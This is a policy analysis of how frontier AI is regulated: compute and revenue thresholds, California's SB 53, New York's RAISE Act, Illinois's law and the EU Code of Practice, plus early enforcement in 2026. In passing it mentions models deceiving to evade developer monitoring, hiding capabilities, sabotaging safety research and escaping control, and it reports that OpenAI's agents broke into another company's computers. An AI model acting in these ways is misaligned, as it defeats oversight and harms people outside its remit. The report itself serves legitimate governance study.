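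Adjusting the training figure for algorithmic improvement answers much of Hooker's argument about algorithms, provided that someone can measure the improvement. It helps less with reasoning models, because no adjustment can predict how much computation users will later pay for when they run the model. A regulator needs another way to cover small models with strong reasoning, such as the European Commission's power to designate models below its threshold.

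A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. It also forecasts that the yearly increase will grow. Regular updates to the threshold could keep the number manageable, but Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that even an expert regulator would be adjusting an increasingly poor proxy.

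### Caputo's pretraining frontier

In early 2025, Caputo, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, asked what would happen to regulation if larger pretraining runs stopped producing much better models. Caputo treated as a possibility the existence of a "pretraining frontier", the highest level of general capability that developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone, given the limits on data, chips and money. The reports of disappointing runs suggested that this frontier existed, as did the clustering of top models around GPT-4's level for some time.

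If the frontier stayed where it was and reasoning improved models only in some areas, Caputo expected the field to become more crowded. The leading companies would stop pulling ahead, and others would catch up, as they had usually done within months or a few years. Demand for the chips best suited to pretraining would fall as large developers needed fewer of them, and chips would keep improving, so a newcomer could afford to reach the frontier. Researchers might leave the big laboratories to try. Technology giants had been willing to put billions into a single developer because scaling laws made the returns fairly predictable. If progress depended on uncertain breakthroughs, investors might spread their money over many smaller firms instead.

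Regulators would lose two advantages that Caputo calls legibility and efficiency. The field was legible because officials could track chips to see who was training a large model, and then estimate how capable it would be. Regulation was efficient because it could focus on a few rich companies, which could best bear the cost, and leave users alone.

The EU's rules would become less effective even though they allow for designation and updates. The AI Act covers "models", while the risk may come increasingly from systems and agents that combine several models with other software. Caputo also thinks the Act works in practice because the Commission knows which few developers to watch. With dozens of developers at the frontier, the Commission would have to rely mainly on the presumption at 10^25 FLOP to identify them, just as it became less reliable. US export controls could fail if chips became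 plentiful. The government could no longer keep them from the countries in the middle tier of the January 2025 rule, and the caps would only alienate those countries. China might cope better, since its officials already ran a registry covering many kinds of algorithms and were used to watching a wide range of companies.

The essay also describes a "return to scale". Developers had strong reasons to look for new ways to turn computing power into predictable progress, and reasoning models and synthetic data were two such ways. If AI could automate research, a company might even use compute to generate new ideas. In that case, the largest companies would keep their lead.

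Caputo considers several responses, including more transparency, and finds problems with all of them. If there were too many developers to follow, officials could track the main techniques instead, since there would probably be fewer techniques than companies. They could also group similar models and monitor each group together. These approaches work only if officials can tell in advance where danger will come from, because a new design that made small models dangerous could appear at a company nobody was watching.

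Regulators could also regulate access to data and its use. A developer might have to report training on sensitive material, such as biological research data, or a trusted body might hold the most dangerous datasets and admit only vetted researchers. Caputo doubts that data will be the main constraint on general progress, because developers can increasingly produce their own. Regulating data is more promising in narrow fields where a dangerous skill depends on rare data.

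Another possibility is to count all the compute used to develop and run a model, with cloud providers reporting unusually heavy inference. Using a lot of compute is a fairly reliable way to improve a model, so Caputo expects some broader monitoring of this kind to be necessary. But it is more intrusive than looking for large training runs, and a dangerous use might not need enough compute to stand out from ordinary ones. Better methods for spreading work across many sites would make detection even harder.

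Governments could try to control the ideas themselves, as they have done with some nuclear research, which US law treats as secret from the moment someone produces it. Caputo largely rejects this because officials would struggle to know which ideas mattered, researchers would have to register their discoveries with the state, and the power would be easy to abuse. Such control probably wouldn't work for long either, as R1 had shown. Patent buyouts, in which a government pays an inventor for the rights to an invention, might give the government some control over a dangerous advance while still rewarding the inventor.

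Caputo is most positive about building the state's own expertise, which would help whatever form progress took. Regulators could forecast technical change and develop tests that link what a model can do to the harm it might cause. They could offer small developers free, automated evaluations, with a safety accreditation that might attract customers or lower insurance costs. However, a government able to monitor AI use in detail could violate people's rights, especially once AI is part of everyday life. Creating new bottlenecks could also protect the largest companies from competition and give them more influence over their regulator.

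### Other ways to choose whom to regulate

If compute alone is too crude, a law can select developers in other ways, each with gaps of its own.

| Trigger | Whom it catches | Whom it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers of very large training runs | Small reasoning models and distilled models | Count operations in the most favourable way |
| Capability tests | Developers of any model that shows a dangerous ability | Developers of models that nobody has tested well | Avoid the test, or make the model do badly |
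| Designation | Any developer the regulator singles out | Developers the regulator has not noticed | Withhold information, or contest the decision |
| Revenue | Companies with large sales | Rich laboratories without a product; cheap newcomers | Put the model in an affiliate with few sales |
| Spending on one model | Developers of expensive models | Cheap models built on costly earlier work | Record training costs as general research |
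| Yearly research spending | The largest developers | Developers that reach dangerous abilities cheaply | Divide the spending among several companies |

Capability tests are the most direct trigger, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think they come too late for a law meant mainly to gather evidence. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. A tendency to deceive, for example, would probably develop during training, when it is hardest to detect. A clear and well-understood danger would make a better trigger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for one.

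Designation can bring in a small developer that no numerical rule covers. California's legislators considered a weak version for the state's 2025 law but dropped it. According to CSIS, the attorney general would have had to report to the legislature if smaller or less advanced developers might pose a substantial catastrophic risk. Extending the law to those developers would then have required new legislation. CSIS considers this process more democratic than the EU's but potentially much slower.

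Legislators usually combine a revenue threshold with a compute threshold. California's law, New York's RAISE Act and a Massachusetts bill all pair 10^26 operations with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The revenue threshold exempts start-ups, but it would also exempt a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and has nothing yet to sell. CSIS calculated that the combination would cover only two developers, OpenAI and xAI.

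Michigan's House Bill 4668 sets its threshold by spending and appears to have been written with R1 in mind. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had also spent more than $100 million on computing for models over the previous 12 months. The second condition takes into account the experiments behind a cheap final run, which is a sensible answer to the accounting problem. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act named distilled models, but legislators removed that provision. CSIS points out that such a rule would miss a small, powerful model made by some other technique.

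Ball and Ramakrishnan want to base the threshold on the company rather than any model. The $1 billion threshold in their sample law applies to what a company spent on research in the previous calendar year or plans to spend in the current one. Staff, experiments and failed runs all count, so nobody has to decide which operations belong to which model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's better argument is that some of the risk lies in the company. A developer may fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It may run hundreds of small models together, each far below any compute threshold. It may also own a skilled autonomous agent that has little knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model that has much more, and the two may be dangerous only in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which US law often regulates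 as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in one part can spread. Drug regulators can approve products one by one because a finished drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

The approach also removes the need to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust and recombine their models, and it is hard to specify in a statute which changes should require a fresh report. A covered company could instead report on new capabilities and tests at regular intervals, and report major decisions in between.

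A company might split its research among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious in such a small industry. But they admit that they don't know how to regulate developers well behind the frontier if those developers' cheap models could help someone make a biological weapon. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty.

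Their $1 billion spending threshold would also need updating. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If budgets keep growing this quickly, a fixed threshold will cover companies well behind the leaders. It should still become outdated more slowly than a FLOP threshold, and officials will find it easier to check.

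### How the predictions held up in 2026

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A year later, CSIS counted three: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, all released in 2025. Taken at face value, the count suggests that the growth of training runs had stalled, much as Caputo had feared.

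The count is more likely to show how little developers disclose. When they publish enough, Epoch AI calculates training compute from the size of the model and its data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Otherwise it often infers compute from a model's test scores. On models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use this method for reasoning models, because their scores also reflect inference compute. Reasoning models thus weakened the link between training compute and capability, and also took away one of the main ways for outsiders to estimate training compute.

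Epoch AI's list of 33 models from around mid-2025 gives no numerical estimate for eight of them. Epoch AI rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision, and none of those is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, above it. A later count used by CSIS puts GPT-4.5 above the threshold and includes no Anthropic model above it. So the public cannot tell from these estimates which of the two companies had crossed a threshold that appears in several state laws and bills. Because the companies know their own figures, a duty to report training compute would settle the question with little effort.

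Developers' budgets make it hard to believe that so few models have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a training run that size at about $70 million, and 1 percent of Anthropic's computing bill for a single quarter of 2026 would cover it.

Caputo's account of where progress came from holds up better, at least for OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* revealed how well the company's pretrained models predict unseen text, using its own computer code as the test. The measure, log-perplexity, is a form of the loss that Kaplan and colleagues studied, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.91 means that GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,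 observes that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure. OpenAI's products had improved enormously in that time, so most of the gains must have come from reasoning and other later training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the same conclusion for the wider field. It found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

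According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

Then pretraining recovered. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. At the new rate, an improvement of 0.1 takes about eight months instead of four and a half years. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models is now below 0.8, and the company dates its breakthroughs in mathematics to a model at about 0.76.

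OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI that helps with the research. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Both explanations could be true, but if gw is right, the fast rate may not last. thezvi also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small amount of data. Even so, a fall this large is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling on pretraining at the GPT-4 level.

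It does not restore the case for counting FLOP, since OpenAI reported the scores without the compute used to reach them, and part of the improvement came from better methods. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes using log-perplexity itself as a shared limit. Developers would agree not to go below a certain value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would reflect better algorithms, which a FLOP count does not. But OpenAI acknowledges that developers use different test data, that the score does not correspond to any particular task, and that nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. It also concedes that reasoning makes models much more capable without changing the score, so a perplexity limit would miss those gains, which is also the main weakness of compute thresholds.

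The conditions for a crowded field never arrived. Caputo had expected demand for chips to fall if pretraining stalled, but in November 2026 Epoch AI reported that demand still exceeded supply and that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. CSIS still calls the industry highly concentrated, with only a handful of firms able to keep improving the largest models. Microsoft, which is hardly the kind of newcomer Caputo had in mind, has come close to the leaders in pretraining with a model that scores 0.819 on OpenAI's test.

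Scale became important again partly through inference, as the essay had allowed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole. Developers with the most chips can both train larger models and give them more computing time per answer. Regulators therefore still have only a few frontier companies to watch, but they can learn much less about those companies' models from the size of a training run.

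## 2025: Disclosure duties become law

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing Senate Bill 1047, Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, a narrower bill by the same author. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it made California the first state with a law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. Developers must explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risk and tell the state about the most serious incidents, but the law sets no safety standard that models must meet. New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. The EU set out similar duties in a voluntary code that shows developers how to comply with the AI Act.

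### "Trust but verify"

The experts Newsom enlisted after the veto, Bommasani and colleagues, published their final report on June 17, 2025. They took no side on any bill. Their central idea is "trust but verify", meaning that a law should begin by asking developers for information, but other people need ways to check it because developers have a commercial interest in the answers and cannot foresee every risk of such a new technology.

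Bommasani and colleagues propose that several groups do the checking. Outside evaluators can test a model without depending on its developer, and they far outnumber the evaluators any company employs. Employees can reveal what a company leaves out, if it cannot punish them for doing so. Developers and users can report harmful events after release, including kinds of harm nobody thought to test for.

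Most existing whistleblower laws protect only employees who report that their employer broke the law. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. For incident reports, Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a short, precise list of harms, because regulators in other fields have asked for too much and lost the important reports among trivial ones. Officials could lengthen the list as they learn. Even when reporting is compulsory, many incidents can go unreported, as has happened with adverse reactions to vaccines.

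Senator Wiener had introduced Senate Bill 53 in January 2025, and legislators amended it repeatedly before and after the report appeared. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. The law's opening findings cite the report, and Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* (2025) describes the law as putting the report's recommendations into effect. The law largely follows the recommendations on published safety practices, whistleblowers and incident reports. It follows those on outside evaluation much less closely, since a developer must say how far it involved outside evaluators but need not involve any.

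### What Senate Bill 53 requires

SB 53 covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a company can't avoid this category by putting the model in a subsidiary with few sales.

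The 10^26 operations include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The text does not mention failed runs or the computing that an older model used to write synthetic training data, so developers have some room to choose a favourable count.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

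- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere and falls in the value of a company's shares. It also does not cover discrimination or harm to individual users.

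A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability levels the developer treats as dangerous, the safeguards it applies at those levels, the security of unreleased weights, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. The developer, not the state, decides which capabilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are good enough, and the law then requires it to follow its own framework.

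This turns a voluntary promise into one the attorney general can enforce, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change. It can therefore lawfully weaken a commitment as long as it explains why.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow its framework.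 It can put all this in a system card, which developers already tend to publish with a new model.

The law does not require developers to publish how much compute they used for training, in the report or elsewhere, so outsiders still cannot check which models are above its compute threshold.

**Internal use.** Giving a model to the company's own staff does not count as releasing it, so no transparency report is due at that point. Large developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office keeps the summaries confidential, and California's public records law does not apply to them.

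**Incidents.** A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event:

- theft of the weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or bodily injury
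- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Deception is the only incident on the list that is reportable before anyone is harmed. The list is as short and precise as Bommasani and colleagues advised, but it leaves out some events officials would surely want to know about, such as a theft of model weights that has not yet harmed anyone. Members of the public may also report incidents. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary of incidents each year.

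The whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Because a large developer must follow its own framework, breaching the framework now breaks the law, which closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out.

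An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the protected report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their directors and officers, except those whom a report accuses.

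Unlike the reporting duties, these rules apply to dangers from any of the developer's general-purpose models, including those below 10^26 operations. They protect only covered employees, a category that excludes contractors and most other staff. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

**False statements and redactions.** No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A developer may black out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those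 concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

The penalty clause in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek them, and only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must produce a basic transparency report and incident reports, but they face no fine under this clause if they don't. The sum is small even for large developers. Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A public lawsuit over a broken safety promise would probably worry a company more than the fine.

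### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, before Newsom signed California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with legislators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and that they align the act with California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

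Much of the text is now identical to California's, but New York gives its regulator more power. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates, within the Department of Financial Services, an office that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. A developer needs the office's agreement to set its own schedule for internal-use summaries. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs.

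The office will publish a list of the large developers that have filed these statements. California's law leaves open which companies have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. The list may answer that question, because a company that files is in effect conceding that it has done so.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. He said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but were unwilling to, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Summaries of the law disagree about its deadline for reporting incidents. The enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives a developer 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and 24 hours if people are in imminent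 danger. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

Illinois also requires a yearly ownership statement, a published list of filers and risk summaries in machine-readable form. It copies most of California's whistleblower rules but not those on attorney's fees and the burden of proof. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework duty and a new duty to hire an independent auditor start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively set a national standard because developers offer their models in all of them.

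### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act already required developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents, but it gave little detail on how to do so. The Code of Practice provides that detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies may sign the Code or comply another way. Signing helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not conclusively prove it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

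The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also calls for a framework, which must cover more than California's. The developer must define tiers of risk and justify where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. That estimate would give the regulator advance warning of dangerous capabilities, which California does not require in any document.

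The developer must also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points it sets by time, training compute, inference compute or other measures. Before release, it carries out a full risk assessment and sends the results to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. Under the Code, developers above the EU threshold must consider how much inference compute users will have, although the threshold itself does not include it.

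The EU's list of reportable incidents is longer than California's. It covers any death, serious physical or mental injury, permanent disruption to critical infrastructure, and large security breaches such as the theft of model weights, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Developers have two days to report an incident involving critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives a deadline of 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. After the first report, the developer must send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*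 (2025). The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall. None of the three states gave its regulator the power to order a recall. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

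| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; also the attorney general for incidents | AI Office; also national authorities for incidents |
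| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Power to make further rules | Only to recognise equivalent federal reporting rules | Yes, including new reporting duties | No general power | The Commission can change the threshold |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Yes, through the EU's whistleblower directive |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
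| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

### One release and one incident

Suppose a software company with $2 billion in revenue trains its first frontier model in 2026, using 3 × 10^26 operations. It has signed the EU Code and releases the model in California and Europe on October 1. A month later, somebody steals the weights. On November 20, the company learns that criminals have used the stolen copy to tamper with insulin pumps and that two patients are seriously hurt.

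| Date | Event | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | The company learns that the model will cross both thresholds, and begins training | It must publish a framework | It must notify the Commission by June 15 |
| July 13 | Four weeks have passed since the EU notification | Nothing further | It must have confirmed its framework, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days |
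| August 3 | Staff begin to use the model | Summaries of any risk assessment go to the state every three months | It continues its tests |
| October 1 | Release | It publishes a transparency report by this date | The AI Office must already have a report on the model's risks and safeguards |
| November 2 | The company discovers the theft | No report is due | First report due by November 7 |
| November 20 | The company learns of the injuries | Report due by December 5, or warning to an authority within 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger | Report on the harm to health due by December 5 |
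| January 15 | The company resolves the incident | It may amend its report | Final report due by March 16 |

California officials might know very little about the model before October 1. If the company counts its three months from the day staff began to use the model, its first summary arrives in November, after the release. The AI Office has the full framework in July and the risk report before the model goes on sale. California relies more on publication, so a researcher or journalist can read the company's framework from the start and compare it with the transparency report on release day.

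For 18 days after the theft, someone outside the company's control has a copy of a frontier model, but Senate Bill 53 does not require the company to tell the state. New York and Illinois define a reportable incident the same way, so their laws do not require a report during that time either. Once the patients are hurt, the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois requires a report by November 23, twelve days before California's deadline. In all three states, the public may learn of the incident only from an anonymous entry in an official summary, unless the company or someone else reveals it.

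### Scale still decides who is covered

The three states used a compute threshold in their laws, even though reasoning models had already weakened the case for one. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against relying on training compute alone. They had also cautioned against general company measures such as headcount, although they accepted that a revenue test could make sense for shielding start-ups. The states combined compute with revenue, which nominally follows this advice. But a company counts as a large developer only if it meets both tests, so the revenue test can only exempt companies from the full set of duties, not add ones that the compute threshold missed.

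This is very different from the company-based trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, under which a developer that spends enough on research would be answerable for everything it builds. Under Senate Bill 53, even the largest developer must produce a framework, transparency reports and incident reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It can release a small reasoning model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations without a transparency report, however capable the model is. The law only encourages it to report incidents involving such models. The EU's lower threshold would cover the same model.

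California's legislators knew that the law's definitions would become outdated. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. It must prefer definitions that let a developer know early whether the law applies, that are simple to use, and that outsiders can verify. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed nearly the same criteria for a good threshold. A threshold based on training compute lets developers know early, but outsiders can verify the compute used only if someone discloses it or monitors the computers. The department can only advise, so a new threshold would need another bill.

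### What legislators left out

Senate Bill 53 contains much less than Senate Bill 1047 did. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that it drops the "kill switch" and outside audits of earlier proposals. The duty of care remains only as a remark in the opening findings that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care". New York's bill was also cut back. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowers the fines. The final version also replaces a test of whether training cost more than $100 million with California's revenue test.

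This narrowing can be seen as prudent. There was no agreed definition of a safe frontier model or agreed way to audit one, and commenters on the draft California report described outside evaluation as an immature field without settled standards. Judges would have had to work out what a duty to be safe meant after a disaster. A disclosure duty can take effect at once and produce the evidence needed to write better rules, much as Toner and Fist had recommended. Senate Bill 53 also became law, while the more ambitious bill did not. Similar laws in several states also spare developers from preparing different documents for each.

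A less generous reading is that legislators chose to trust developers and dropped most of the verification. The developer decides what counts as dangerous, tests its own model, summarises the results and chooses what to redact. A regulator that receives only summaries has little chance of noticing what the company left out. The developer can also rewrite a framework it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes a reason. ARI complained that leading developers had walked back their safety commitments, but this would still be lawful under Senate Bill 53 if the company announced the change and kept to the new version.

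The case for narrowing is strongest for the shutdown duty and the duty of care, which depended on technical judgments that nobody could yet make well. It is weaker for audits of whether a company follows its own framework, because an auditor can check that without deciding how safe a model should be. Illinois now requires such audits starting in 2028. The case is weakest for New York's whistleblower protections, which do not depend on the science of AI safety. California had already written protections that New York could have copied along with the rest.

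## 2026: What the first year of mandatory disclosure revealed

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and in August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on frontier developers. By December, one watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules, using the documents that developers must publish. The confidential reports had produced nothing the public could see. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, California officials said the law did not require a report.

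### Scoring what companies publish

Two indices from December 2025, just before California's law took effect, show how much companies disclosed when few laws required it. They provide a baseline but cannot show what the law changed.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on what they disclosed about topics such as data, computing power, testing and model use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition changed some of the questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

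The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades conduct as well as disclosure. For the Winter 2025 edition, an expert panel graded eight companies using 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five received a D or slightly lower. The institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI, and the grades partly reflect the panel's opinion of what a responsible company would do.

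Neither index can establish that a safeguard works. A developer can earn credit for describing a test even if the test is poor, and one that discloses little may look worse than it is. IBM's lead is also weak evidence about catastrophic risk, since its models are far from the most capable.

### The first alleged breach

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the wording matters much more than it does in an index. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The new model had reached the high-risk level, but the group said OpenAI did not appear to have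 put those safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". According to the safety report released with the model, the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: a company picks its own safety plan and may change it, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

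Disclosure helped here by letting an outsider compare two public documents and point to what looked like a broken promise. It is harder to settle whether OpenAI broke it. If the sentence in the safety report explained what the framework had always meant, there may have been no breach. If it materially changed the commitment, OpenAI owed the public a revised framework, with reasons, within 30 days. A court would have to decide between these readings using language that OpenAI wrote itself. Other companies' lawyers have probably noticed that the Midas Project would have had no case if the framework had been vaguer.

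### What regulators have received and done

California has not published the number of reports it has received. Developers file incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk through a portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), but the page gives no figures. Cal OES's first annual report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will be anonymized, so readers may not learn which companies reported anything.

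Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported. An absence of incident reports would not settle the question, since there may have been no incident that met the law's definition. The internal-use summaries are a better test. The office could publish how many large developers have filed one without revealing their contents.

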